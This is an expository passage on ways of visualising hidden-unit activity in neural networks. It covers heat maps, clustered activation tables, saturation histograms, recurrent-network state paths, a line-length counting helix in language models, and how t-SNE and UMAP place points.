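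In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) recommend looking for ideas in two-input networks and then testing them on larger problems. They credit the animations with leading to new algorithms for removing units, training with only positive examples, and transfer.

BayesWatch's *GINN* (2018) animates the boundaries in deeper ReLU networks. The network takes a pixel's two coordinates as inputs and learns to predict the pixel's colour in a black and white image. Units in the first layer have straight boundaries. A later unit's boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier unit's, because the earlier unit switches on or off there and changes which weights connect the inputs to the later unit. BayesWatch selected more moments from early than from late training, so dragging the slider at a steady speed makes the early changes look slower than they were.

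### A heat map inside each unit

A line in a hyperplane diagram marks a unit's boundary but doesn't show which side activates the unit. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, hidden unit 1 is on where $x_1>x_2$ and hidden unit 2 is on where $x_2>x_1$. Their boundaries coincide, so the diagram would show a single line for both.

A heat map solves this problem by colouring each point of the plane according to the unit's output. The output of hidden unit 1 increases towards the corner (1, 0), and that of hidden unit 2 towards (0, 1). Heat maps also show the size of the weights. If a unit has an S-shaped activation function, large weights produce a sharp edge and small weights a gradual transition.

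TensorFlow Playground puts one of these heat maps inside every unit of a live network diagram. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes how the maps usually become more complex from layer to layer, with nearly straight edges in the first hidden layer and curved regions later. In one network, several units in the first hidden layer had almost learned to classify the data, which made later layers redundant. Another network, trained at the maximum learning rate, had very high-contrast maps and thick connections but failed completely. Other failed runs had weights close to zero and maps that never became more complex.

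These maps can show only a few inputs. *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units* (Gunay, 2000), written for a tool manual, shows a unit's response to two inputs as a coloured surface whose height is the activation. Three inputs already fill a block, so it shows coloured slices through the block. There is no axis left for a fourth input. The number of calculations also grows rapidly, from 10,000 for two inputs to a trillion for six, at 100 values per input.

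One can still vary two inputs and fix the others, but the picture then depends on the fixed values. In the 1986 symmetry network, hidden unit 1 has a weight of 14.2 from input 1 and −14.2 from input 6, so its boundary over those two inputs is a diagonal line. Turning on input 3, which has a weight of 7.2, moves the line sideways by 7.2/14.2, or about half the width of the square. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and changing two pixels would rarely matter.

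### Colouring a table of inputs and units

For networks with more inputs, people usually choose a sample of inputs and draw the table of inputs against units, with one coloured cell for each activation. Suppose four photographs produce these activations in four units:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
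| Dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lorry | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If high activations are drawn as dark cells, this matrix looks like a chessboard. Reordering the rows to cat, dog, bus, lorry and the columns to 1, 3, 2, 4 arranges the same numbers into two dark blocks, one for animals and one for vehicles. Both orders are equally correct, but most readers would notice the groups only in the second.

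*Hierarchical clustering* finds such an order automatically. It starts with each row as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The cat and dog rows are 0.2 apart, as are the bus and lorry rows, while every other pair is 1.41 apart. The algorithm therefore forms these two pairs first and then joins them. The merges form a tree, and the rows go in the order of its branches. The same procedure on the columns pairs unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4.

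The tree doesn't fully determine the order, because either branch of each merge can come first. Four rows have three merges and therefore eight possible orders. In the order above, dog is next to bus, though the two rows have little in common.

The clusters also depend on the scale of each unit. If we add a fifth ReLU unit that outputs 10 for the bus and the dog and 0 for the cat and the lorry, the cat is 10 away from the dog but still 1.41 from the lorry, so the algorithm pairs the cat with the lorry. Rescaling the unit to output 1 instead of 10 brings back the original pairs, and so does z-scoring every column before clustering.

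Clustering will order even random numbers, and may produce faint blocks in them. One way to check whether blocks reflect real structure is to cluster the rows using only half the units and see whether the blocks also appear in the other half.

Chen and colleagues describe two earlier tools that arrange the units more simply. ActiVis sorts units by their average activation to show which ones matter for each class, and samples about 1,000 inputs to keep the table manageable. CNNVis groups units by their average activations. Carbonaro, in *Network Analysis using Visualization and Singular Value Decomposition*, combined plots of hidden-unit responses with a method closely related to PCA to compare two small networks during and after training. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead plot each unit as a point.

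### Feature maps and coloured text

In a convolutional network, the activations of a unit's copies form a *feature map*, an image that shows where the unit responds. Suppose a ReLU unit subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. For the row of pixels 0 0 1 1 0, the differences are 0, 1, 0 and −1, and the map is 0 1 0 0. The left edge of the bright area appears in the map, but the right edge does not, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0.

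The first layer of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has 64 units, each of which produces a map of activations. Chen and colleagues point out that the layer's filters contain only 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 weights, or 1,728, but a single 224 by 224 image produces about 3.2 million activations. The maps for one image still fit on a large screen in an eight by eight grid. Chen and colleagues used colours to mark maps with similar activations, to find units that might be redundant. Two maps can look alike for one image and differ for another, so this needs a varied set of images. They also mention a toolbox that shows live feature maps for a video, which lets a user move an object and watch the response.

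The equivalent for language is text with each token coloured by one unit's activation. For example, one unit in Gao and colleagues' sparse code model is positive on double opening quotation marks and negative on single ones. Colouring positive activations red and negative ones blue would show both kinds of mark in a page of Python code, whereas colouring only positive activations would make the unit seem to detect only double marks.

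The colours alone would be weak evidence, because many other properties could coincide with quotation marks on one page. But the circuit that Gao and colleagues traced also supports the interpretation.

Readers usually see only the passages in which a unit is most active. If a unit responds strongly to numbers and half as strongly to the names of months, the top passages may contain nothing but numbers. Including passages with medium and low activations makes the response to months easier to notice.

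### Saturated layers

A summary of a layer's activations is easier to compare across training checkpoints than a full table of its activations. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) used means, percentiles and histograms to find out why deep networks trained badly from random weights.

Glorot and Bengio's networks had up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The main task was to name the shapes in artificial 32-by-32-pixel images, each containing one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. At intervals during training, they recorded the activations for the same 300 test images, which gave 300,000 numbers per layer each time. Because the images stayed the same, any change in the activations came from the weights.

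In a network with four hidden layers and the S-shaped curve of 1986, the activations in the top hidden layer quickly fell to nearly 0 and only began to recover around epoch 100. The other hidden layers had mean activations above 0.5. A unit is *saturated* when it is on a flat part of its output curve, where changing its input hardly changes its output. The slope $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at an output of 0.01. Corrections to the lower layers pass back through the top hidden layer, which multiplies them by this slope, so the whole network learned slowly. With five hidden layers, the top hidden layer's activations never recovered.

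Glorot and Bengio suggested that training pushes the top hidden layer's activations towards 0 because the lower layers initially compute nothing useful for the task. The output units do better by relying on their biases, and activations near 0 stop the hidden layer from interfering. This is a problem with the logistic sigmoid, which is flat where its output is near 0. It would be harmless with *tanh*, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is steepest at 0.

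In the tanh networks, by contrast, the hidden layers saturated one after another, starting with the first. Glorot and Bengio could not explain this order. They plotted the standard deviation and 98th percentile of the activations, because activations near −1 and 1 can average 0 and the mean would then not show the saturation. They also tried *softsign*, $x/(1+|x|)$, which approaches −1 and 1 more slowly. At the end of training, the histogram of its activations had peaks between −0.8 and −0.6 and between 0.6 and 0.8, where the curve bends but is not yet flat.

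The starting weights contributed to the trouble. The usual recipe chose each weight at random between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of units in the layer below. For small signals, each layer then passes on only a third of the variance it receives, so about 1/81 remains after four layers. Glorot and Bengio proposed the limits

$$\pm\frac{\sqrt6}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}},$$

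where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of units in the two layers that the weights connect. If the layers are equally wide, this keeps the variance about the same from layer to layer. For layers of 1,000 units, the limits widen from 0.032 to 0.055.

The table shows the test errors of networks with five hidden layers.

| Output curve | Starting weights | Shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
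|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, 0 to 1 | Usual | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh | Usual | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh | Proposed | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |
| Softsign | Usual | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% |

The new limits nearly halved the error of the tanh network on shapes, where Glorot and Bengio saw the most saturation, but made little difference on the digits.

Glorot et al. next turned to the ReLU, which has no flat part for positive inputs. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* reports that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance on large labelled data sets without a separate stage of unsupervised training. A ReLU layer normally has many activations of exactly 0, so a tall bar at 0 in its histogram is no longer a clear sign of trouble.

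### What a histogram leaves out

A layer's histogram counts how often each activation occurs but not which unit or input produced it. Here are three possible layers with two units each, and their activations for the same four inputs:

| Layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs the layer can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Two groups of two |
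| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | All four |

All three layers have four activations of 0 and four of 1, so their histograms are identical. Layer A cannot distinguish these inputs, and if its units are ReLUs, unit 2 may receive no gradient. A separate histogram for each unit would reveal the problem with layer A, but it would still not distinguish B from C, because they differ only in which units are active together. B could turn into C during training without any change in the histograms.

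### Treating layers like a brain recording

In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) use an even smaller summary. After every epoch, they run a batch of validation images through the network and calculate the mean activation of each of four layers, so a whole run of 25 to 58 epochs produces 100 to 232 numbers. They treat the four series like the channels of an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and apply two measures from consciousness research.

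*Integration* measures whether fluctuations in a layer's mean persist over many epochs. The method adds up the deviations from the layer's average into a running total, cuts the total into windows of $s$ epochs, removes a straight line from each window, and measures the remaining fluctuation $F(s)$. It then fits

$$F(s)\sim s^{H}.$$

An exponent $H$ of 0.5 means that the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and a higher one means that they persist. La Quang and colleagues average the exponents of the four layers and convert the average $\bar H$ to a score, $\exp[-(\bar H-0.7)^2/(2\times0.1^2)]$. The score is highest when $\bar H$ is 0.7, a value taken from research on the waking brain. Each exponent comes from one layer alone, so the score does not depend on whether the layers' fluctuations are related, although La Quang and colleagues describe it as coordination across layers.

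*Metastability* does compare layers. It treats each series as an oscillation and estimates its phase $\theta_l$, the point it has reached in its cycle. The quantity

$$R=\left|\frac14\sum_{l=1}^{4}e^{i\theta_l}\right|$$

is 1 when all four layers are in step and 0 when their phases are evenly spread. Metastability is the standard deviation of $R$ over the epochs so far. A combined *stability index* gives equal weight to the two measures after normalising them.

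La Quang and colleagues trained six networks on CIFAR-10, including three ResNets and a pretrained image transformer, and three others on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Average integration scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.06 to 0.30 on CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that the score reflects task difficulty. However, no network was trained on both datasets, and the CIFAR-100 runs lasted 55 to 58 epochs, compared with 25 to 38 for CIFAR-10. If the ideal exponent is changed from 0.7 to 0.5, the CIFAR-100 networks have the higher scores.

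The paper's other main claim is that the stability index can settle before accuracy levels off, which would provide information that ordinary training curves don't. The paper measures the index's volatility as its standard deviation over five epochs. It compares this volatility only with accuracy and includes no loss curve, so it doesn't show whether the loss provided the same information.

| Network | Volatility first below 0.35 | Volatility first below 0.30 | Accuracy levels off |
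|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Epoch 18 | Never | Epoch 22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 22 |
| MobileNetV2 | Epoch 13 | Epoch 14 | Epoch 24 |
| ResNet-101 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 55 |
| VGG-16 | Epoch 9 | Epoch 27 | Epoch 52 |
| Pretrained transformer | Epoch 13 | Epoch 13 | Epoch 4 |

DenseNet-121 is their clearest example, with a warning seven epochs ahead. But with a threshold of 0.25, the warning comes at epoch 24, two epochs after accuracy levels off. The index can also rise again after reaching a low value. VGG-16 was below 0.30 at epoch 27 but back at 0.68 by the end, and the transformer's volatility later rose to 1.30.

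These volatilities don't fit the published formula, which keeps the index between 0 and 1 and so limits the standard deviation of five values to about 0.55. The average index is exactly 0 in several runs, which suggests that the results use z-scores instead. The formula also uses the highest and lowest values from the whole run, so nobody can calculate the index as defined until training has finished. La Quang and colleagues acknowledge this, and since they trained each network only once, they call for repeated runs with a threshold fixed in advance and a comparison with standard rules for stopping training.

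## Following hidden states as a network reads a sequence

The tables and histograms in the previous section show each input separately, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter. When a recurrent network reads a sentence, its activations after each word also depend on the words before it. Plotting the activation vector after every word, with the weights fixed, gives a path through activation space as the network reads the sentence.

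### Why hidden states form a path

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced a simple design for such a network. After each step, the program copies the hidden activations into a set of *context units*, which feed into the hidden units at the next step. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the vector of hidden activations, then

$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b),$$

where $W$ contains the weights from the input units and $U$ those from the context units. The next position on the path therefore depends only on the current position and the next input.

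Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained a network of this kind with only three hidden units, so its path needs no projection. It read strings of letters that followed a small grammar and predicted the next letter at each step. Here is the beginning of the string TXXVV, after the marker B that starts every string:

| Letter read | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 | Main predictions |
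|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | T, P |
| T | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.28 | X, S |
| X | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.93 | S, X |
| X | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.99 | V, T |

The two Xs move the hidden state in different directions. The first changes the activations by (−0.10, 0.00, 0.65) and the second by (−0.68, 0.09, 0.06). The letter and the weights are the same both times, so the difference comes from the hidden state before each X.

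The network predicts the same two letters after T as after TX, but its hidden states at those two points are 0.66 apart. They have to differ because, if the next letter is X, the letter after that can be S or X in the first case but T or V in the second. In some training runs, the two states were almost identical, and the network could not distinguish the first X from the second.

The path of hidden states also depends on when in training it is recorded. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 strings. After 100 passes, the activations for an S near the start of a string and the S at its end differed by no more than 0.01 in any unit. The network made the same predictions for both, although only the end marker can follow the final S. The two states became more distinct with further training.

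### Trees group states but lose their order

Elman first drew larger hidden layers as trees, using the hierarchical clustering described in the previous section. He trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 distinct words had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a verb. After training, he froze the weights, recorded the hidden activations for the roughly 27,000 words in the sentences, and averaged them for each distinct word. The tree of these averages separated verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

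Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging alone could produce such groups, because nouns of the same kind tend to follow the same words, and the context units carry traces of those words even in an untrained network. Elman therefore also clustered all 27,000 vectors without averaging them, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This answers only part of the objection, because every occurrence of a word turns on the same input unit, which would tend to make its vectors similar even without training. A tree from the same network before training would have been a more direct comparison.

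In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the frozen network. Zog took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had never trained on zog's input pattern, so zog's position must have come mainly from the words before it.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues could compare their trees with the grammar that had produced the strings. In the network with three hidden units, each main branch corresponded to one position in the grammar, and the vectors within a branch were sorted further by the letters that had led there. With 15 hidden units, only two of the positions had a branch of their own. The others were split between several branches according to the preceding letter, although the letters that can follow depend only on the position. A branch can therefore reflect a distinction that the task doesn't require. Both networks learned the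 grammar. The one with three hidden units accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings and, out of 130,000 random strings, only the 260 that were grammatical.

A tree also doesn't show the order in which the network visited the states. Clustering the four states in the table above by average distance first joins T to the first X, then adds the second X, and finally B. The tree would be the same if the network had visited these states in reverse. Elman pointed out this loss of order in 1990 and suggested plotting the states along their principal components instead.

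### Elman's paths through sentences

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used this method on a harder task. The network again predicted the next word, but the sentences could contain nested relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The vocabulary consisted of ten nouns and names, twelve verb forms, "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not.

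Elman's network had 26 input units, a main hidden layer of 70 units and 26 output units. It also had a 10-unit layer on each side of the main hidden layer, and 70 context units that stored the main layer's previous activations. Elman trained the network on four sets of 10,000 sentences, passing through each set five times. The share of sentences with relative clauses was zero in the first set, then 25%, 50% and 75%. In earlier trials that used the full range of sentences from the start, the network failed to learn the task.

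The next word is rarely certain, so Elman compared the network's outputs on new sentences with the probability of each possible next word. The average cosine between the two was 0.852, where 1 would mean exactly the right proportions. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb, so it had retained information about "boys" across a clause with a singular subject. It did not predict an object after "chases", because "boys" already filled that role.

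Elman froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, recorded the 70 hidden activations after each word and applied PCA to them. He then plotted individual sentences along the principal components. Because the axes came from many sentences, each sentence had little effect on the axes used to plot it, whereas a training run determines its own axes when PCA uses only its checkpoints.

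For grammatical number, he plotted component 2 against the position in the sentence. The paths for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differed slightly after the first word and came together after the verb. He then compared two longer sentences:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

The gap now lasted through "who boys chase" and closed at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters grammatically. Those three words are the same in both sentences, so the first word must have caused any difference between the states there.

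To show verb type, he plotted components 1 and 3 against each other for "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy". The verbs' positions differed according to whether they forbid, allow or require an object. "Boy" also had two positions, in the upper right as a subject and below that as an object. A plot with one dot per word would have averaged these two positions.

Elman used components 1 and 11 for embedded clauses. "Boy chases boy" traced a simple path from subject to verb to object. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause traced a similar path, shifted to the left and slightly down. Adding a further clause shifted the pattern again. Elman interpreted the shift as a record of how deeply a clause is embedded. The pattern degraded after about three levels. This harmed predictions more in sentences where the main verb comes after the embedded clause, because predicting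 that verb still depends on the main subject.

The shift is not always useful, however. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the network could process each relative clause like the one before without making worse predictions, but the paths still differed. Elman compared this to the unnecessary distinctions that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found. A clear separation between two paths in a plot therefore does not necessarily affect any output.

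### Choosing the components after looking

Elman used component 2 for number, components 1 and 3 for verb type, and components 1 and 11 for clauses. He also mentions that component 4 separates nouns from verbs. He found component 2 by examining the paths of the example sentences along various components.

It made sense not to always plot the first two components, because grammatical number may account for little of the variance even though the network relies on it. But 70 components give 70 plots against word position and 2,415 plots of one component against another, so some will probably show an attractive pattern by chance.

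By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a consistent gap between the two paths on about nine of the 70 components. The two longer sentences above each have four words before the main verb. If the sign of the gap on a component were random at each of these words, the chance of the same sign at all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. Fewer components would also show the gap closing at the main verb. Real states are not independent from word to word, because each one feeds into the next, and this would make a lasting gap more common.

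The network produced the right form of the main verb, and only its hidden state could have carried the information across the relative clause, so the evidence for a memory of number doesn't depend on component 2. The choice of component does weaken the claim about where the information is. The information could be spread over many components, with component 2 as just the clearest example.

The evidence for clause depth is weaker, because it relies on how the paths look on one of 2,415 pairs of components. Elman reports that all sentences with the same grammatical form showed the same pattern, but he gives no measurements. Most of the sentences with relative clauses in his plots were new to the network, so it had not memorised them, but Elman had already seen them when he picked the components. A stricter test would choose the components using one set of sentences, then measure the gaps or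 shifts in another set with different nouns and verbs.

### Two kinds of path in a transformer

A transformer's residual stream has a vector for every token at every layer, so a path can join the vectors of successive tokens at one layer, or the vectors of one token at successive layers. On a path across tokens, the same weights produce every vector, as in Elman's network, although a transformer has no hidden layer that feeds back into itself. On a path across layers, each segment is what one layer added, and each layer has its own weights.

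In a plot of a transformer's hidden states, the line between two neighbouring tokens helps the reader follow the text, but it doesn't represent a step in the computation as it would for a recurrent network. Each state in Elman's network feeds directly into the next, whereas a token's vector after a given transformer layer depends on the vectors that it and the earlier tokens had before that layer, not on its neighbour's vector after the same layer.

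### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) describes a clear case of ordered states in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has lines of limited width, the model learns to predict the line breaks. This requires a count of the characters already in the current line, although the model's input consists of tokens rather than characters.

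One of their examples wraps the Gettysburg Address to 40 characters. The first line is "Four score and seven years ago our". If each word is one token, the character count after each token is 4, 10, 14, 20, 26, 30 and 34. The next word, "fathers", would add 8 characters including its space and bring the count to 42, so the line has to break.

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for features, using a large dictionary of directions in the model's activation space. Ten features responded to position in the line, each over its own range of counts. The ranges overlapped, so usually two features were active at a time, which suggested that the model represented the count along a continuous curve.

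They then took many texts, wrapped them to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. PCA on the 150 averages showed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The first six components contained 95% of the variance. The curve is one-dimensional, because the count alone gives the position along it, but it bends through about six dimensions.

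A single text does not trace this curve. The first line of the address would give only seven points near it, and the count would restart after the line break. Averaging also removes everything else the vectors encode, along with errors in the model's count. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from individual vectors, the typical error was 5 characters.

The helix shape alone is not strong evidence of a special mechanism. The random walks in Section 4 also gave smooth curves under PCA, because positions close together in time were similar. In an artificial example, Gurnee and colleagues took points around a circle, made each one similar only to its neighbours, and reduced them to five dimensions. The result rippled much like the model's curve. They argue that such ripples are the best way to keep many values distinguishable in few dimensions.

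The bends are useful to the model, even though a linear formula can read the count from the vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A curve can keep 150 points well separated with vectors of similar lengths, whereas a straight line would need vectors of very different lengths. The model can also rotate a curve. Some attention heads use their query and key matrices to turn the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, at a small offset. Before this rotation, the vectors for the two quantities have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

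The model builds the curve across layers. In layer 0, the average outputs of each important attention head lie almost on a straight line, but their sum across heads is curved. The heads in layer 1 produce curved outputs and make the count more precise. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Moving the state along the curve

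To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the components of its activations that contain the curve. This had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same size.

A more precise test used a text 50 characters wide whose last line ended with "also called", after 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for another count $c$:

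$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c.$$

They swapped the count in three early layers and adjusted the token before the last one to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. Unlike Elman's plots, this test shows that the plotted directions affect the output, though the count-swapping result comes from a single prompt.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, also represents the count as a similar helix. Three components contained 96.8% of the variance among the averages for counts up to 150. Removing them made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds, across several open models, that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts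 line breaks.

Todd and colleagues also asked whether a neater helix would improve the predictions. They trained one copy of the model on line breaks in the usual way, and another only to move its activations closer to an ideal helix, without using its outputs. Finally, they replaced only the original model's position in the three dimensions of the helix with the position from a trained copy.

| Model | Fit of individual tokens to an ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
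|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Original with the helix position from either trained copy | Not given | 12.9 |

The copy trained on line breaks had the smallest error, even though its helix was only slightly neater than the original. Training on the helix also helped, but inserting the improved helix into the original model made almost no difference. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside the three plotted dimensions.

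Todd and colleagues saw the same thing in questions such as "What month is four months after June?", where the model represents numbers on circles. Training the model to sharpen the circles raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but inserting only the sharper circles into the original model raised it to 37.3%. Inserting the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

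## Showing many hidden units at once

The character-count helix was fairly easy to draw because the researchers knew which quantity they were looking for and could average the activation vectors for each count. Often nobody knows in advance what a layer represents, so people plot the whole layer and look for structure, which is difficult even with three units.

### Three units that depend on each other

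Suppose units a and b are each on for half of the inputs, at random and independently of each other. Unit c is on when exactly one of them is on, like the output of the exclusive-or network from the first section. The four joint states are equally common:

| State | Unit a | Unit b | Unit c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every pair of units has a correlation of zero. For example, c is on half of the time whether a is on or off. But any two of the units determine the third. A table of pairwise correlations would look the same as the table for three independent units.

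The states are also hard to draw. Any two of them differ in exactly two units, so every pair is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, apart. Four points at equal distances form a tetrahedron, but at most three points on a flat page can be equally far apart. PCA doesn't help, because every direction captures a third of the variance, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. Plotting a against b puts the states at the corners of a square, which keeps the diagonals at the right length but shortens the sides to 1. Viewed along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the states form a triangle with state 1 in the middle.

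The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that 11 points in ten dimensions can all be equally far apart.

### A dot for each input or a dot for each unit

A scatter plot of a layer's activation vectors is an *input map*, and a scatter plot of its units' profiles is a *unit map*.

A common distance for unit maps is $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between two units. In the example this distance is 1 for every pair, so the unit map is an equilateral triangle, which can be drawn on the page without distortion. Three unrelated units would give the same triangle, so the map cannot show the rule that connects the units in the example. Each distance compares only two units, and the rule involves all three.

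The input map can reveal that the units are related. Three unrelated on/off units would have eight joint states, the corners of a cube, but these units produce only four. A map that keeps different states apart would show four groups of dots instead of eight. To find the rule, a reader could colour the dots by the activation of each unit in turn. The plot of a against b would not help, since it shows four dots whether or not the three units are related.

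Tzeng and Ma mention an approach by Duch that projects the activities of hidden and output units onto a lattice of hypercube corners. For the three-unit example, a drawing of the cube would show which corners are empty, but with 20 units the hypercube has more than a million corners.

### How t-SNE places the dots

Most input maps of hidden layers use a neighbour embedding. The best known is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which converts distances into similarities and searches for positions on the page that reproduce them.

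The first step is to calculate how similar point $j$ is to point $i$ in the full space:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$. The formula is a bell curve centred on point $i$, scaled so that the similarities to all other points add up to 1. Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$. The user chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts each width to match it. If a point had 30 equally similar neighbours and no others, its perplexity would be 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. Points in crowded regions get narrow curves and isolated points get wide ones, so the map doesn't reliably show how dense a region was.

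The program then averages the two directions, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points, and gives every point a random starting position $y_i$ on the page. Similarities on the page follow a different curve. If two dots are a distance $D_{ij}$ apart, the program calculates

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+D_{ij}^2},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}s_{kl}}.$$

The aim is to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of similarities,

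$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

To reduce this cost, the program repeatedly moves each dot a small step in the direction

$$\sum_j s_{ij}\,(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(y_j-y_i).$$

The dots move in the direction in which the cost falls fastest. Two dots attract each other if they are less similar on the page than in the full space, and repel each other if they are more similar.

The two kinds of error affect the cost differently. A pair with $p=0.1$ and $q=0.01$, which should be close but isn't, adds 0.23 to the cost. A pair with $p=0.01$ and $q=0.1$, which is placed too close together, adds −0.02. The second error raises the cost only indirectly, because all the $q$ values must add up to 1 and a larger $q$ for one pair leaves less for the others. So minimising the cost mainly keeps neighbours together and has much less effect on where everything else goes.

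The curve for the page has a longer tail than a bell curve to deal with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the *crowding problem*. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. A page that shows the nearest neighbours at the right distances therefore has far too little room for the points a bit further away. Similarity falls to 1% of its maximum at a distance of 2.1 with the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$, and at 9.9 with the longer-tailed curve $1/(1+d^2)$. The longer tail lets moderately distant points move much further out, which opens gaps between groups. These gaps make the groups easy to see, but their width is partly a product of the method.

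The three-unit example shows how little the large distances matter. With one input for each state, all the similarities $p_{ij}$ are equal. The cost is exactly 0 when all four dots lie on the same spot, because then all the $q_{ij}$ are equal too. With 100 identical inputs per state and narrow bell curves, each input is similar only to the 99 others in its state. The map has four tight groups, and the cost falls as they move apart. Once the groups are 100 units apart, the cost is below 0.0003 whether they form a square or a straight row, so the number of groups is informative here but their arrangement is not.

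### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts by linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive the method from topology but also describe it as drawing a weighted graph.

The weight of the link from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

$$w_{j|i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

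where $d_{ij}$ is again the distance between them and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. That neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2k$.

Suppose $k$ is 4 and a point's neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to 2, which makes them 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A point with neighbours at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40 gets the same four weights. UMAP treats a tight group and a loose one alike, so the size of a group on the page is a poor guide to its spread in the full space.

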